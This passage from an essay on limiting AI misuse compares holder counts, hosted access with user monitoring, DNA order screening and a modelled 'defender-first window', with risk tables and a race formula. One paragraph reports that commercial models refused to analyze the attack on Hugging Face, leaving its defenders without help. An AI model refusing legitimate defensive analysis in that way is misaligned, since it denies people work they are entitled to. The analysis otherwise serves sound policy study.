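| 3 | 1.1% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 10% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 11% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 64% | over 99.9% |

If safeguards fail independently, five holders are safest. With only one holder, nobody is left to act if its safeguard fails, and with a thousand, one of them will probably misuse the capability. If safeguards can also fail from a shared cause, the lowest achievable risk is about five times higher, because there is a 2 percent chance that they all fail together, however many holders there are. If a holder could also seize power unstoppably, the safest number falls to three.

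Power grabs look quite different if the other holders can resist. Suppose an attempt succeeds only when every other holder fails to stop it. The chance of a successful seizure is then roughly

*k* × 1% × 0.2ᵏ⁻¹

which is 1 percent for one holder, 0.4 percent for two and 0.008 percent for five. Dividing power among several holders therefore protects against tyranny as long as they can check one another. It gives no such protection against a contagious germ, because the others cannot take back a release.

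The exact numbers mean little, but the illustration counts against both a monopoly and a general release. Publishing a model takes the number of holders from a handful to thousands or millions in a day, far past the safest number for any capability that one person could use to cause ruin. Staying at the safest number would not be enough either, because a 0.5 percent risk, if it were yearly, would add up to about 23 percent over 50 years. People would have to use that time to make each holder safer.

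### Access without a copy

With hosted access, the public uses a model while the company keeps the weights on its own servers. The safety of this arrangement depends on the model refusing dangerous requests and on monitoring that correctly identifies people who misuse it.

Users who plan mass harm are hard to find when they are rare. Suppose a service has a billion users, 100 of whom are planning mass harm. A monitor that catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others will flag 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged user in a thousand is dangerous. A company can investigate further before it acts, but automatically banning everyone flagged would shut out many legitimate biologists and security researchers.

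Hosted access can also fail the people it is supposed to protect. Commercial models, which Fortune (2026) identified as Anthropic's, refused to analyze the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI afterward admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access program for cyberdefense. Such programs help defenders who have already joined, but an organization that applies during an attack may get access too late.

Commey adds that controlled access can reveal users' prompts to the provider and exclude people who cannot pay or do not qualify. Someone could break into the provider, or a government could take it over. Controlled access also does not restrain the company itself, which can use the model without the safeguards. Outside inspectors could reduce that danger if they had the authority to stop a test or a release.

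In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel proposes a system that nobody, including its developers, could run alone. He would split its most valuable part, the component that chooses each next step of reasoning, into encrypted pieces on many computers. The computers would work out each step together without any of them holding the whole component. He aims to make the entire network very capable while keeping whatever a thief could steal below the level needed for catastrophe.

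Goertzel makes substantial concessions. An authorized group could still ask for something harmful, and an attacker could create enough false identities to control the network. Someone who watched its behavior for long enough might train an imitation. The network would also lack the protection when it was new. Answers can be copied even if the system cannot, so the network would have no control over a simple weapon recipe after giving it to someone. Existing open-weight models would remain available to anyone who preferred them.

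Society can also leave AI models alone and control something else that an attacker needs. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that people would not own DNA synthesis machines themselves. A company can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check the customer's identity. This works whether the attacker's advice came from a published model, a stolen one or a textbook.

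Screening DNA orders does nothing against cyberattacks, or against someone who takes a germ from nature or a laboratory freezer. A customer might split an order among several suppliers so that no piece looks dangerous, and a newly designed germ might not resemble anything on the screening list. Screening also misses DNA synthesis machines that people already own and suppliers in countries that don't require it. It would give a small group of DNA companies power over research, though much less than control of a general-purpose AI model would. Of the controls on biology, this one seems to offer the most protection for the least concentration of power.

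### Time for defenders

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, accepts that AI capabilities will spread. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that the first model to reach a new capability is usually very expensive to build, but that the cost then falls quickly, so keeping the capability from everyone else would require ever more intrusive controls. She would use the time before it becomes widely available, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare society.

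An adaptation buffer does not require banning open models, and it gives governments a deadline. But it protects people only if someone detects the capability when it first appears, tells defenders about it and pays them to act. In hacking, open models have recently lagged behind closed ones by long enough to patch a browser but not to replace a power grid's control systems.

A defender-first window uses this interval to give selected defenders the capability before its public release. Commey models it as a race. A defender finishes deploying protection at a constant rate *μ* per year, attackers obtain a substitute at a rate *λ*, and the public release comes after *τ* years. The defender succeeds if it finishes before the release and before attackers obtain a substitute.

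The probability density for finishing at time *t* is *μ*e^(−*μt*), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−*λt*). Multiplying the two and adding up over every moment before the release gives

∫ *μ*e^(−*μt*) · e^(−*λt*) d*t*, from 0 to *τ*, = *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) · (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

The first factor is the defender's chance of winning a race with no deadline. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the release.

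Take Commey's illustrative rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers. If defenders need three months on average, *μ* is 4, and a six-month window gives

4/4.95 × (1 − e^(−2.475)) ≈ 0.81 × 0.92 ≈ 0.74

The table shows the chance of success for other cases.

| Average time to deploy | 3-month window | 6-month window | 12-month window | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 89% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
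| 3 months | 57% | 74% | 80% | 81% |
| 6 months | 35% | 52% | 64% | 68% |
| 12 months | 20% | 32% | 44% | 51% |

Once the window is reasonably long, faster deployment helps more than extending it. If defenders need three months on average, extending the window from six months to twelve raises their chance of finishing before attackers get the capability from 74 to 80 percent. Keeping the six-month window but cutting the average deployment time to one month raises it to 93 percent. Even if the developer never publishes the model, slow defenders lose about half the time because attackers find another source.

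In a large group of defenders with the same average speed, 74 percent would be expected to finish in time. The other 26 percent may include many of the hospitals and small utilities that most need help. Commey's formula leaves out patches that do not work and leaks from the selected defenders. If 50 organizations receive the model and each leaks it at a rate of 2 percent a year, their combined leak rate adds 1 to *λ*, and the chance of finishing in time falls from 74 to 64 percent. A developer can reduce this danger by giving the organizations hosted access instead of a copy, but someone could still misuse an account.

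Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an example of such early access, and the firms in Mosk's study disclosed more flaws without fixing them any faster. In the model, finding flaws faster raises *μ* only until fixing them and installing the patches become the slowest steps. Sanfilippo complains that volunteers who maintain open-source software miss flaws they could otherwise find when they are left out of such programs, while determined attackers can retrain open models for hacking. A fairer early-access window would include those volunteers and pay for their time, since large companies depend on their code too.

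Anthropic also could not decide alone how long the window would last, since a rival's release could end it. An agreement among developers to wait would help, but it would need approval from competition authorities and cooperation from companies in China.

Defender-first windows are much less effective against germs because the protections take so long to build. If better air filtration and vaccine factories took five years on average and attackers obtained the capability at the same rate of 0.95 a year, a one-year window would succeed about 12 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent if the capability were never publicly released. To reach even odds with attackers obtaining it at that rate, defenders would have to cut the average from five years to about one, or start work several years before any model had the capability.
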